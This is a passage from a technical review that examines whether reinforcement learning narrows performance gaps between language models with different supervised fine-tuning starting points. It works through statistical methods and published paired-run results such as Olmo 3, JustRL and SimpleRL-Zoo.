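where $n$ is the number of runs for each option, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. For a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 1.28. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, a difference of 3.2 points would need about 40 runs per option. With a $\sigma$ of 1 point, detecting a gap of 1.6 would need about nine RL runs from each starting point.

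### Percentage points and log-odds

Even a precisely measured gap can shrink simply because scores bunch together near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, correct for this by stretching the scale at both ends. Suppose two models start at 50% and 70%, and RL adds 1.5 to the log-odds of each. They finish at 81.8% and 91.3%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 9.5 but stays the same in log-odds.

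Under the full recipe, the DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score rose from 55.5% to 69.0%, and SFT-v7's rose from 62.0% to 72.6%. The gap between them shrank to 55% of its original size in percentage points and to 65% in log-odds, from 0.27 to 0.17. If the DeepSeek model had gained only as much in log-odds as SFT-v7 did, it would have finished 5.7 points behind instead of 3.6. Less than a third of the narrowing in points therefore arises because the same log-odds gain adds fewer points to a higher score. The rest is only weak evidence that the DeepSeek model was catching up, because the fall in the log-odds gap is about 1.5 times its standard deviation from sampling answers.

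The choice of scale matters less for SFT-v5 and SFT-v7. With either of the plausible final scores for SFT-v7, about 28% of the gap remains in log-odds, close to the 24% in points. But on MATH-500, where scores are above 90%, the gap between the DeepSeek model and SFT-v7 shrank slightly in points, from 1.3 to 1.2, and grew in log-odds, from 0.21 to 0.24.

Log-odds can also distort the comparison, because a test score averages results on questions of very different difficulty. Suppose two models both score 50%. The first has a 50% chance of solving each question, and the second solves half of the questions 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. If RL adds 1.5 to the log-odds on every question, the first model rises to 81.8% and the second to only 59%. Models with equal scores can therefore finish far apart after the same improvement on each question. Researchers who have results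 for each question can check for this, and those who have only averages should at least report the gap on both scales.

### A late start or a lower ceiling

A model that is behind when training stops may simply need more training, or it may be approaching a lower limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe progress during RL with an S-shaped curve:

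$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R(C)$ is the score after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the score before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, a model has made 20% of its gain at half of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 80% at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$.

The invented scores below follow this curve with $B = 2$. The leader starts at 40% and has a ceiling of 70%. The other two models start at 30%. The slow model has the same ceiling as the leader but needs twice as much compute to get halfway from its starting score to that ceiling. The limited model needs the same compute as the leader to get halfway, but its ceiling is 60%.

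| Compute | Leader | Slow model | Limited model | Leader's gap over slow | Leader's gap over limited |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 55.0 | 38.0 | 45.0 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | 64.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 68.2 | 62.0 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| 8,000 | 69.5 | 67.6 | 59.5 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| No limit | 70.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

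A researcher who stopped at 2,000 would conclude that RL had widened the gap between the slow model and the leader and would rank the slow model last, but at 8,000 it has nearly caught up.

Khatri and colleagues observed this kind of crossing when they varied the RL recipe rather than the starting point. Their standard run on an 8-billion-parameter model had a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 2,542 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 61.0%. When they allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, $C_{\text{mid}}$ rose to 11,272 GPU-hours and the ceiling to 64.5%. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made 70% of its total gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, and the run with long answers only 12%.

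When Khatri and colleagues repeated a run three times, the estimated ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction, so they treat differences within 2 points as noise. They obtained that precision with 1,000 held-out problems and 16 answers to each, far more problems than AIME has. The estimate also depends on the type of curve fitted. On their longest run, a power law fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 100%, while the S-shaped curve predicted 64.5%, close to where the scores levelled off.

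### Equal steps, equal compute or the plateau

Most comparisons stop all runs after the same number of training steps, but a step does not represent the same amount of training for every model. Longer answers take more compute to generate, and GRPO learns only from questions that the model answers correctly in some attempts and wrongly in others. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), two runs of one small model that differed only in random seed began with 184 and 112 answers in a batch of 256 that GRPO could learn from.

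Comparing models at equal compute is better for a developer with a fixed budget, but it favours models that give short answers and can still stop a slow model too early. To learn whether starting points have different ceilings, researchers need to train until scores level off, which takes a lot of compute and is sometimes impossible. Khatri and colleagues' baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. They also saw runs with small batches stall on outside tests while scores on held-out training problems kept rising, so a model may still be learning after its AIME scores level off.

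Comparisons made very early in training can also mislead, because some runs learn the required answer format sooner than others. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared RL runs with different training questions and rewards. After one pass through the data, four of the runs scored between 7% and 73% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, mostly for this reason. From the fifth pass on, programming scores were similar.

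Researchers can measure how long the weaker starting point takes to catch up, instead of comparing scores at one moment. *Where Groups Split* (2026) compares RL methods this way, recording the earliest checkpoint at which one run matches another's best score. It smooths the scores over five checkpoints so that a single lucky result does not count. It also reports the average score over the whole run, but that average is less suitable for comparing starting points because a weak start lowers it even if the model catches up completely.

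Some studies report each model's best checkpoint rather than its last. Kang and colleagues take the best result from at least four RL runs and at least four checkpoints. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If 16 independent scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will be about 1.8 points above their average. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured a consistent upward bias of this kind when a tuning procedure reported the same score it had used to pick the best option. If both starting points have the same number of scores to choose from, the bias largely cancels in the gap between them, but it favours a starting point whose runs vary more.

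In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, which of the two runs comes out ahead depends on which checkpoints are compared. On a test of school mathematics, one run peaked at 55.3% and then lost 3.3 points, while the other reached its best score, 53.6%, at the last step. The first run therefore leads by 1.7 points at the best checkpoints but trails by 1.6 at the last. *AIPO* (2026) chose checkpoints using held-out training problems rather than the test itself, scoring every model every ten steps and then testing its best checkpoint.

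### Regression to the mean

Gaps can also appear to shrink because of how researchers choose the pairs. Suppose they evaluate many SFT models and select two with an unusually large gap in scores. The higher score probably includes some good luck and the lower one some bad luck. If they test the same two models again, the gap will tend to be smaller, even without any training in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

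Its size depends on how much the true gaps vary compared with the noise. If true gaps between pairs have a standard deviation of $\tau$ around zero, and the noise in a measured gap has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then under normal distributions the true gap is on average the measured gap multiplied by

$$\lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If $\tau$ is 3 points and each AIME question gets 16 answers, $\sigma$ is about 2.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.59, so a measured gap of 8 points would fall to 4.7 on average in a second test. With 64 answers, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and a measured gap of 6.6 would correspond to a true gap of about 5.9, so this effect cannot explain a fall to 1.6.

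Noise in the initial scores flattens the fitted slope, so a slope below 1 is not by itself evidence that RL narrows gaps. To correct for this, researchers can select pairs of models using one batch of answers and measure the starting gap with a new batch.

New answers do not remove the luck in SFT, which matters when researchers compare datasets and not just two checkpoints. The weakest of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek models left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. In a separate experiment of theirs, RL reduced this fault from 24% of responses to 2.5%. If a study trains only one model per dataset and one training run is unlucky in this way, RL may fix the fault and appear to close a gap between the datasets that did not exist.

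## Paired runs in other published model reports

Other developers have also run much the same RL from two starting points, usually to choose between them or to show that a recipe works on more than one model. Two of these pairs come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. In both, the stronger starting point is the weaker one after extra training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same question to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Another pair, from a group led by Tsinghua University, consists of two models distilled by different companies, and their initial performance differed much more.

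### Equal training rewards, unequal test scores

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) was published two months before DeepSeek released R1. The team ran RL on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, starting from an SFT checkpoint and from a DPO checkpoint trained from it. They used PPO, which is older than GRPO and estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of comparing rollouts. Each run made about 13 passes through 7,473 training questions. The team tried four KL penalty multipliers between 0.01 and 0.1.

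Both starting points reached the same training reward, which here is essentially how often the model answers the RL questions correctly. With the same multiplier, the SFT checkpoint moved further in KL divergence to reach it. Lambert and colleagues think this makes sense because that checkpoint started out worse at GSM8K. However, the stronger starting point usually ended with a higher score on the test questions.

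They plot these results without giving final scores, and the checkpoints were experimental. The finished 8-billion-parameter models, which give a rough idea of the gaps, scored 76.2% on GSM8K after SFT, 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after RL from the DPO model.

Over thirteen passes, a model can improve more on the training questions than on new ones, so models with equal training rewards can still differ in ability. Moving further from its starting point may also have hurt the model trained from the SFT checkpoint, since among runs from the DPO checkpoint, those with more KL divergence typically had lower average scores across all the institute's tests.

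Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, found another case in which training reward was a poor guide to test performance. Models trained only on mathematics, or only on following instructions, earned higher rewards in that domain than a model trained on a mixture of tasks, but the mixed model did as well or better on the tests. Reaching the same training reward is therefore weak evidence that two models have become equally good.

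### Olmo 3, before and after 1,000 steps

Ettinger and colleagues also compared SFT and DPO starting points, using models with 7 billion parameters and RL on mathematics, programming, instruction following and chat. In their DPO data, the preferred answers came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. When they fine-tuned an earlier SFT checkpoint on the preferred answers alone, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised it to 72.9.

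The table gives the scores before RL and after 1,000 steps, with the SFT start first and the DPO start second. A negative gap means the SFT start was ahead.

| Test | Scores before RL | Gap before | Scores after RL | Gap after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 / 62.7 | 5.1 | 62.4 / 64.2 | 1.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 / 74.6 | 5.0 | 70.0 / 73.2 | 3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 / 75.1 | 7.3 | 70.7 / 73.4 | 2.7 |
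| HumanEval (programming) | 88.2 / 91.4 | 3.2 | 87.9 / 89.9 | 2.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 / 60.6 | 2.7 | 63.1 / 62.9 | −0.2 |
| BigBenchHard (varied reasoning) | 84.1 / 83.7 | −0.4 | 83.2 / 86.8 | 3.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.8 / 48.6 | 2.8 | 42.7 / 50.2 | 7.5 |
| AGIEval (standardised exams) | 77.2 / 79.1 | 1.9 | 78.5 / 80.1 | 1.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9 / 74.8 | −0.1 | 77.4 / 77.9 | 0.5 |
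| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 / 75.9 | −2.0 | 82.8 / 82.3 | −0.5 |
| Average | 70.1 / 72.7 | 2.6 | 71.9 / 74.1 | 2.2 |

The average gap hardly changed because opposite changes on different tests offset each other. The gap fell from 5.2 points to 2.4 on the four mathematics and programming tests but grew from 2.8 to 7.5 on GPQA. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

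Part of the narrowing in mathematics and programming occurred because the DPO start got worse during RL, losing 1.4 to 1.7 points on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and HumanEval. On AIME 2024 this decline accounts for most of the narrowing, since the SFT start gained only 0.4 points. AIME 2025 is a clearer case of the weaker model catching up, because both models improved and the SFT start gained 3.3 points more.

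Ettinger and colleagues report that the SFT model never overtook the DPO model after RL. Their table does show it overtaking on ZebraLogic, but by only 0.2 points, which is too small a lead to count for much. On IFEval, the SFT model was ahead both before and after RL.

Test scores during RL followed three patterns. On Omega, a mathematics benchmark, the models finished with about the same score. On AIME 2025, the model that started from SFT finished close to the one that started from DPO. On AlpacaEval, which rates chat answers, RL did not improve scores, and the model that started from DPO kept its advantage. The starting point mattered least on Omega, which the training targeted directly, with about 15,000 of the roughly 105,000 RL questions coming from Omega's training set.

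The runs used different sets of questions. Before RL, the team sampled eight answers to each question from the model about to be trained and removed the questions it solved more than 62.5% of the time. The DPO start was stronger, so it presumably trained on harder questions. But the SFT start did about as well when trained on the DPO start's questions as on its own, so the filtering probably does not explain why it stayed behind the DPO start.

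The DPO start had higher pass@k than the SFT start on AIME for k up to 32, even though its lower entropy might have been expected to limit its exploration. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that this higher pass@k made it the better starting point for RL.

### JustRL and a starting gap of 19 points

The models in each Allen Institute pair share most of their training. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) started with two models that differed much more, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nvidia's OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B. Both are distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters. They wanted to show that a simple recipe could match elaborate ones, and tried it on both models.

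Both runs used GRPO with the same set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, 8 rollouts per question, a temperature of 1.0, a limit of about 15,000 tokens per answer and no KL penalty. The team kept these settings fixed throughout training and did not tune them for either model. The run that started from the DeepSeek model lasted 4,380 steps and the one from the Nemotron model lasted 3,440, and each took about 15 days on 32 GPUs.

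The average gap across nine tests fell from 19.1 points to 9.5. The table orders the first eight tests by the DeepSeek start's score before RL, a rough measure of how easy each test was. The DeepSeek start's scores come first. AMC is the qualifying competition for AIME, CMIMC is a tournament at Carnegie Mellon University, and Minerva Math consists of undergraduate science and mathematics questions.

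| Test | Scores before RL | Gap before | Scores after RL | Gap after | Remaining share, points | Remaining share, log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 84.9 / 92.4 | 7.5 | 91.7 / 94.2 | 2.5 | 33% | 50% |
| AMC 2023 | 63.8 / 90.6 | 26.7 | 91.0 / 96.0 | 5.0 | 19% | 51% |
| OlympiadBench | 46.0 / 71.7 | 25.8 | 68.0 / 76.6 | 8.6 | 33% | 40% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 30.9 / 61.7 | 30.7 | 52.7 / 66.9 | 14.2 | 46% | 46% |
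| AIME 2024 | 29.9 / 58.8 | 28.9 | 52.6 / 69.7 | 17.1 | 59% | 60% |
| AIME 2025 | 22.4 / 48.4 | 26.0 | 38.8 / 62.9 | 24.2 | 93% | 84% |
| HMMT 2025 | 13.4 / 30.1 | 16.7 | 22.0 / 40.6 | 18.7 | 112% | 87% |
| CMIMC 2025 | 12.9 / 30.1 | 17.2 | 25.6 / 41.7 | 16.1 | 94% | 68% |
| Minerva Math | 34.7 / 26.9 | −7.7 | 51.5 / 30.2 | −21.2 | 275% | 246% |

The average gap halved partly because of Minerva Math, where the DeepSeek start was already ahead and RL increased its lead from 7.7 points to 21.2. The average counts that lead as a negative gap, so the average gap shrinks as the lead grows. Without Minerva Math, the average gap falls from 22.4 points to 13.3, so 59% of it remains.

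After 4,380 steps of RL, the DeepSeek start averaged 54.9% over the nine tests. The Nemotron start had averaged 56.7% before its RL began.

Changing the RL recipe made less difference than changing the starting point, at least among the best recipes. From the DeepSeek start, He and colleagues' model finished 1.8 points above ProRL-V2, which was trained in nine stages. From the Nemotron start, their model finished 0.5 points above the one in *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which was trained with partial solutions added to hard problems as hints. Models from different starting points remained about 9 or 10 points apart. A poor recipe can still lower scores considerably. With the DeepSeek start, adding a length penalty and a more lenient answer checker lowered the AIME 2024 score from about 55% to 45%.

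### Do gaps close mainly on easier tests?

In the JustRL pair, the gap narrowed much more on easier tests. On the three tests where the DeepSeek starting model scored above 45% before reinforcement learning, between 19% and 33% of the gap remained. Almost all of it remained on AIME 2025, HMMT and CMIMC, where that model had scored below 25%. The gaps on those three tests changed by 2 points or less, about as much as random variation in the sampled answers could produce. In Nvidia's 7-billion-parameter pair, the gaps on AIME 2025 and HMMT widened.

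Some of the pattern comes from scores bunching together near 100%. Measured in log-odds, about half of the gap remains on MATH-500 and AMC, and the gap on HMMT shrinks slightly instead of growing. But the harder tests still show less convergence, with 68% to 87% of the gap remaining, compared with 40% to 51% on the four easiest.

The JustRL gap more than halved on BRUMO 2025, whose problems are as recent as those of AIME 2025. This is evidence against a possible alternative explanation, leakage of the older tests. The Nvidia pair does not confirm this, as its gap on BRUMO barely changed.

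How easy a test is depends on the model. AIME 2025 was hard for the DeepSeek starting model, which began at 22%, and the gap remained. The Olmo 3 SFT model began at 58% on the same test and closed most of its gap, although the initial gap was only 5 points.

The individual gains in the JustRL pair suggest a reason. Each model's four largest gains came on tests where it started between about 30% and 64%. The model trained from DeepSeek gained most on AMC, AIME 2024, OlympiadBench and BRUMO, and the one trained from Nemotron gained most on AIME 2025, CMIMC, AIME 2024 and HMMT. The stronger model had little left to gain on the easier tests and was improving on the harder ones, while the weaker model was still catching up on the easier ones. If this is the reason, the gap on hard tests might close later in training, once the weaker model can solve enough of those problems. It might also stay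 open because the weaker model's maximum performance is lower.

Nvidia has since published a comparison on a very hard test, the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model for three epochs on 1.2 million solutions to competition problems. They then ran 30 steps of RL on the original model and on the checkpoint from each epoch. The original model rose from 21.7% to 24.9% of the available points and the third-epoch checkpoint from 46.7% to 48.7%, which narrowed the gap between them from 25.0 to 23.8 percentage points. The first- and second-epoch checkpoints finished at 43.0% and 47.1%, so models with more SFT scored higher after RL.

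Ficek and colleagues conclude that, with their training budget, RL cannot replace what the model learned from its teacher. They trained for only 30 steps with 1,024 rollouts each, or about 31,000 answers, compared with about 9 million in the longer JustRL run. The remaining gap may reflect the difficulty of the test, the shortness of the run or both.

### What else separated the JustRL models

Several things besides SFT quality could have produced the JustRL results. Both models start from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists it for the DeepSeek model, and Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) report it for the Nemotron model in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*. Almost everything after that was different. DeepSeek fine-tuned on its 800,000 examples. Moshkov and colleagues trained for six epochs on 5.5 million examples, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1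 and QwQ-32B. Some of those examples taught the model to run code or to choose between candidate solutions.

They then trained for four more epochs on 2.2 million examples restricted to olympiad problems that another model usually failed, with solutions of at least 5,000 tokens. This training on long solutions to very hard problems might be why the Nemotron start's lead lasted on AIME 2025 and HMMT. If so, the gap would depend on what the SFT data covered, and a model with equally good SFT on easier material might show a different pattern. The narrow focus on competition problems might also explain the Nemotron start's weakness on Minerva Math. One pair of models is not enough to test either explanation.

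The DeepSeek start also received 27% more training steps, which probably made the final gap smaller than it would have been after equal training. It is unclear how much the score depends on the checkpoint. He and colleagues say the DeepSeek start's curve on AIME 2024 rises to 58%, but their table of final results gives 52.6%. That 5-point difference is almost a third of the 17-point gap that remained on this test.

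The size of the starting gap also depends on who measures it. JustRL reports scores of 63.8% on AMC and 46.0% on OlympiadBench for the DeepSeek starting model, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had found 71.5% and 52.4%. For the Nemotron starting model, JustRL reports 71.7% on OlympiadBench, while Li and colleagues report 64.6%. With the other two groups' figures, the starting gap on OlympiadBench would be 12 points instead of 26.

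Scores may depend less on the choice of evaluation after RL. On OlympiadBench, the two teams' scores differ by 7.1 points for the Nemotron starting model but by only 1.9 for Li and colleagues' RL-trained version of it. Some of the apparent convergence on OlympiadBench could therefore come from how the evaluation scores models before RL, for example if it marks some of their correct answers wrong. The finding that most of the gap between the starting models on AIME 2025 remained after RL does not seem to depend much on the evaluation. Moshkov and colleagues tested both starting models under one protocol and found a gap of 28.1 points, close to the 26.0 in JustRL.

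## Experiments that vary the amount and choice of supervised training

The two JustRL starting points differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Other researchers have varied one aspect of a single model's SFT and run the same RL from each resulting checkpoint. Their conclusions conflict. One group recommends SFT on hundreds of thousands of examples until the model stops improving, while another found that 20 steps of SFT were enough to lower the score after RL.

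### Repeated examples and short examples

Kang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They trained hundreds of models, used more than a million GPU-hours and tested on seven mathematics benchmarks, from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2025. They started from versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral NeMo (12 billion) that the developers had already fine-tuned, and from the base version of Qwen3 (4 billion). Every RL run used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question, made three passes through its questions and limited answers to about 8,000 tokens.

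Repeating examples is one reason the SFT score did not reliably predict the final score. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for four passes through the same data, but its post-RL score stopped rising after two. Eight passes took four times the SFT compute of two and gave a better SFT score but a visibly worse final score. In a Llama 3 comparison on MATH-500, a model trained on more varied examples without repetition scored 5% lower after SFT than one trained on repeated examples, but 5.9% higher after RL.

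With a fixed SFT budget, however, training twice on half the examples usually gives better performance than training once on all of them, both before and after RL.

The quick rise in SFT scores from short examples was also a poor guide to scores after RL. Llama 3 and Mistral models trained on the shortest solutions scored significantly lower after RL than models trained on a random selection. With few short examples, Mistral scored lower after RL than it did without any SFT. Adding more short examples reversed this loss, but the score after RL recovered more slowly than the score before RL.

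Of the changes to supervised training, only varying the number of examples left Qwen3's final score about the same. More passes through the same data lowered the final score, even though the SFT score stayed well above the base model's. Training on the longest solutions raised the final score, and a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest gave the best Qwen3 result in the study.

The Mistral and Qwen3 models were both fine-tuned on the SFT data Nvidia built for AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 and then went through the same RL. Adding SFT examples improved Mistral's final score but not Qwen3's, so the difference must lie in the models. Qwen3 may already have learned in pretraining what the extra examples taught Mistral, but the experiment does not test this.

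### How much RL can still add

Extra SFT can raise a model's score and at the same time reduce what RL adds to it. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, measured both effects. They ran RL from many checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B, fitted an S-shaped curve like that of Khatri and colleagues to each run, and split the estimated ceiling into two parts:

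$$A_{\text{post}} = P_{\text{sft}} + PL_{\text{rl}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{sft}}$ is the score after SFT, and $PL_{\text{rl}}$, which they call plasticity, is the most that RL could still add. The equation is true by definition, since plasticity is the ceiling minus the SFT score. The experiments can show how the two parts change together. An extra point of SFT score raises the ceiling only if plasticity falls by less than a point.

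All the SFT data were solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. The smallest set had 1,000 selected examples and the largest had 889,000. Three sets of 102,000 examples differed in difficulty. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved each "easy" problem in all four attempts and each "hard" problem in at most one of four. The table shows some of the checkpoints from which RL began, including the one with the highest ceiling for each of these three sets.

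| SFT examples | Passes | SFT score | Remaining RL gain | Ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 selected | 2 | 70.9 | 6.0 | 76.9 |
| 1,000 selected | 4 | 74.1 | 2.3 | 76.4 |
| 102,000 easy | 5.4 | 74.2 | 4.6 | 78.8 |
| 102,000 random | 5.4 | 74.8 | 4.9 | 79.7 |
| 102,000 hard | 5.4 | 76.2 | 6.6 | 82.8 |
| 889,000 | 0.2 | 69.2 | 13.3 | 82.5 |
| 889,000 | 0.4 | 71.9 | 8.8 | 80.7 |
| 889,000 | 1 | 74.1 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
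| 889,000 | 4 | 77.3 | 6.7 | 84.0 |

Two checkpoints, one trained for four passes through 1,000 examples and the other for a single pass through 889,000, both scored 74.1 after SFT. A developer would have judged them equal, but their ceilings under RL were 4.6 points apart.

With 1,000 examples, two more passes through the data raised the SFT score by 3.2 points but did not raise the ceiling. With 889,000 examples, extending SFT from 0.4 to 4 passes raised the SFT score by 5.4 points and the ceiling by 3.3, so 61% of the starting gap remained. Ding and colleagues conclude that developers should continue SFT until the loss on held-out examples levels off before starting RL.

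The evidence for waiting is less consistent than that comparison suggests, because the earliest checkpoint, after 0.2 passes, has a ceiling of 82.5. A line fitted through all twelve checkpoints from the large dataset has a slope of 0.33, or 0.64 without the earliest one. That checkpoint's ceiling is also the most speculative, because according to the fitted curves it would need about 670 exaFLOPs of RL (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) to make 95% of its gain, compared with about 100 for the checkpoint after four passes. A developer who cannot run that much RL would do better with the later checkpoint, whatever the true ceilings are.

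The ceiling rose with dataset size, from 79.7 for 102,000 random examples to 82.6 for 220,000, 82.8 for 440,000 and 84.0 for 889,000. The 2.9-point rise from 102,000 to 220,000 examples is larger than the 2 points that Khatri and colleagues treat as noise, but the 1.4-point rise from 220,000 to 889,000 is not. The figure for 889,000 is the best of twelve checkpoints, while those for 220,000 and 440,000 are each the best of three, which favours the largest dataset.

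Hard problems may help partly because their solutions are longer. The hard examples averaged 8,532 tokens and the easy ones 2,253, so training on the same number of hard examples used more than four times the compute.

Of the 2,157 test problems, 1,317 come from GSM8K and only 50 from AIME, so the ceilings mostly reflect performance on school mathematics. Gaps on competition problems could follow a different pattern. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, starting RL after 0.2 passes produced a larger gain than starting after 6, but a lower best score (51 compared with 57).

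### When a little SFT lowers the final score

An earlier study, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found almost the opposite. It fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B, a base model with 24 billion parameters, on OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection of instructions and answers. It then ran up to 100 iterations of GRPO on about 8,000 competition problems, starting from each checkpoint saved during fine-tuning. The table gives results after RL, including the average over six mathematics tests.

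| SFT steps | Passes through the data | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 45.0 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 26.9 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 18.1 | 34.4 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 21.6 | 34.0 |

Ten steps of supervised training made little difference, 20 lowered performance by 5 points and 1,000 lowered it by 15. Almost all of the harm came within the first 1.25 passes through the data. The score on GSM8K's school problems hardly fell, while the AMC score fell by more than half, so a test set of mostly easy problems would not have shown most of the effect.

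Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, because OpenHermes is not a mathematics dataset. The models given 100 or 500 steps of SFT began RL well ahead of the base model, but the base model overtook both. The model with 500 steps finished further behind than the one with 100.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the reasoning in the models' answers. When RL started from the base model, checking and backtracking went from appearing in almost none of the answers to about half. These habits developed less when RL followed SFT on short solutions, which rarely show anyone noticing a mistake. Zeng and colleagues suggest that examples with long reasoning might avoid this problem. Ding and colleagues used such examples, which could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

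Long reasoning did not completely remove the trade-off in one study outside mathematics. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find security flaws in C and C++ code. They used SFT data from DeepSeek-R1 and compared checkpoints after one to five passes through it. A model succeeded only if it identified the known flaw in the original code and recognised that the repaired version no longer had it.

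More passes of SFT improved both the SFT model and the model after DPO. Starting DPO after five passes instead of one raised the final score by 34.9% in relative terms. But with GRPO, too much SFT suppressed exploration and limited the gains. The contrast makes sense because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while GRPO learns from answers the model samples during training. The smaller gains with GRPO may mean only that RL narrowed the gap between the models, not that more SFT led to a lower final score.

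The choice of examples made a large difference to the SFT models in the same study. One dataset contained successful analyses that DeepSeek-R1 wrote unaided. The other contained analyses it wrote after the researchers told it about the flaw. The model trained on the unaided analyses scored about three times as high as the other model, which had learned to cite vulnerability reports and flaw types that had no basis in the code it was given.

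### RL from unfinished base models

The most extreme comparison is between SFT and no SFT. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved many checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. All three used the same questions, and training continued until scores levelled off.

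After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL matched SFT followed by RL, although the direct-RL model was given no worked solutions during fine-tuning.

Results from the earliest checkpoints are less reliable. Before 10 billion tokens, runs with some random seeds improved greatly and others barely at all, even when their training rewards looked the same. *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of the project, says that the team ran four seeds from these checkpoints and reported the best.

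On the harder MATH benchmark, direct RL improved the checkpoints but never matched SFT followed by RL. When Bansal and colleagues used a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, scores rose overall but the gap remained. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining narrowed the gap, and direct RL then matched SFT alone. Whether SFT still matters after RL therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

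The variety of the SFT data also mattered. The main experiment, which found a near-tie, used a fairly limited kind of SFT, with only one solution per question. When SFT used all the available solutions, roughly 23 per question, SFT followed by RL gave the best pass@1 on GSM8K.

Models with equal pass@1 scores had also changed in different ways. Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suspect that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL refined those and discovered little new. SFT also lowered scores on general tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while direct RL left them almost unchanged.

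### Why more SFT helps in some experiments and hurts in others

"More SFT" can mean new examples or more passes through old ones. Ding and colleagues base their recommendation mainly on new examples, while Kang and colleagues base their warning mainly on repetition. Both effects appear in Ding and colleagues' data. On the 102,000 easy examples, the ceiling was highest after about five passes, and by about 31 passes the amount RL could still add had collapsed. A model trained on the hard examples with slightly more compute still had a ceiling of 80.3, but it had made only about seven passes because those examples were longer. Repetition therefore explains the collapse better than compute does, though the difficulty of the examples may have contributed.

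Repetition cannot explain the results of SimpleRL-Zoo, because twenty steps of SFT cover about 10,000 examples, each seen once. More likely, the content of the examples taught the model to answer briefly before RL could develop longer reasoning. Kang and colleagues' results with short solutions are consistent with this explanation. A developer who has only short answers to train on may do better with very little SFT or none.

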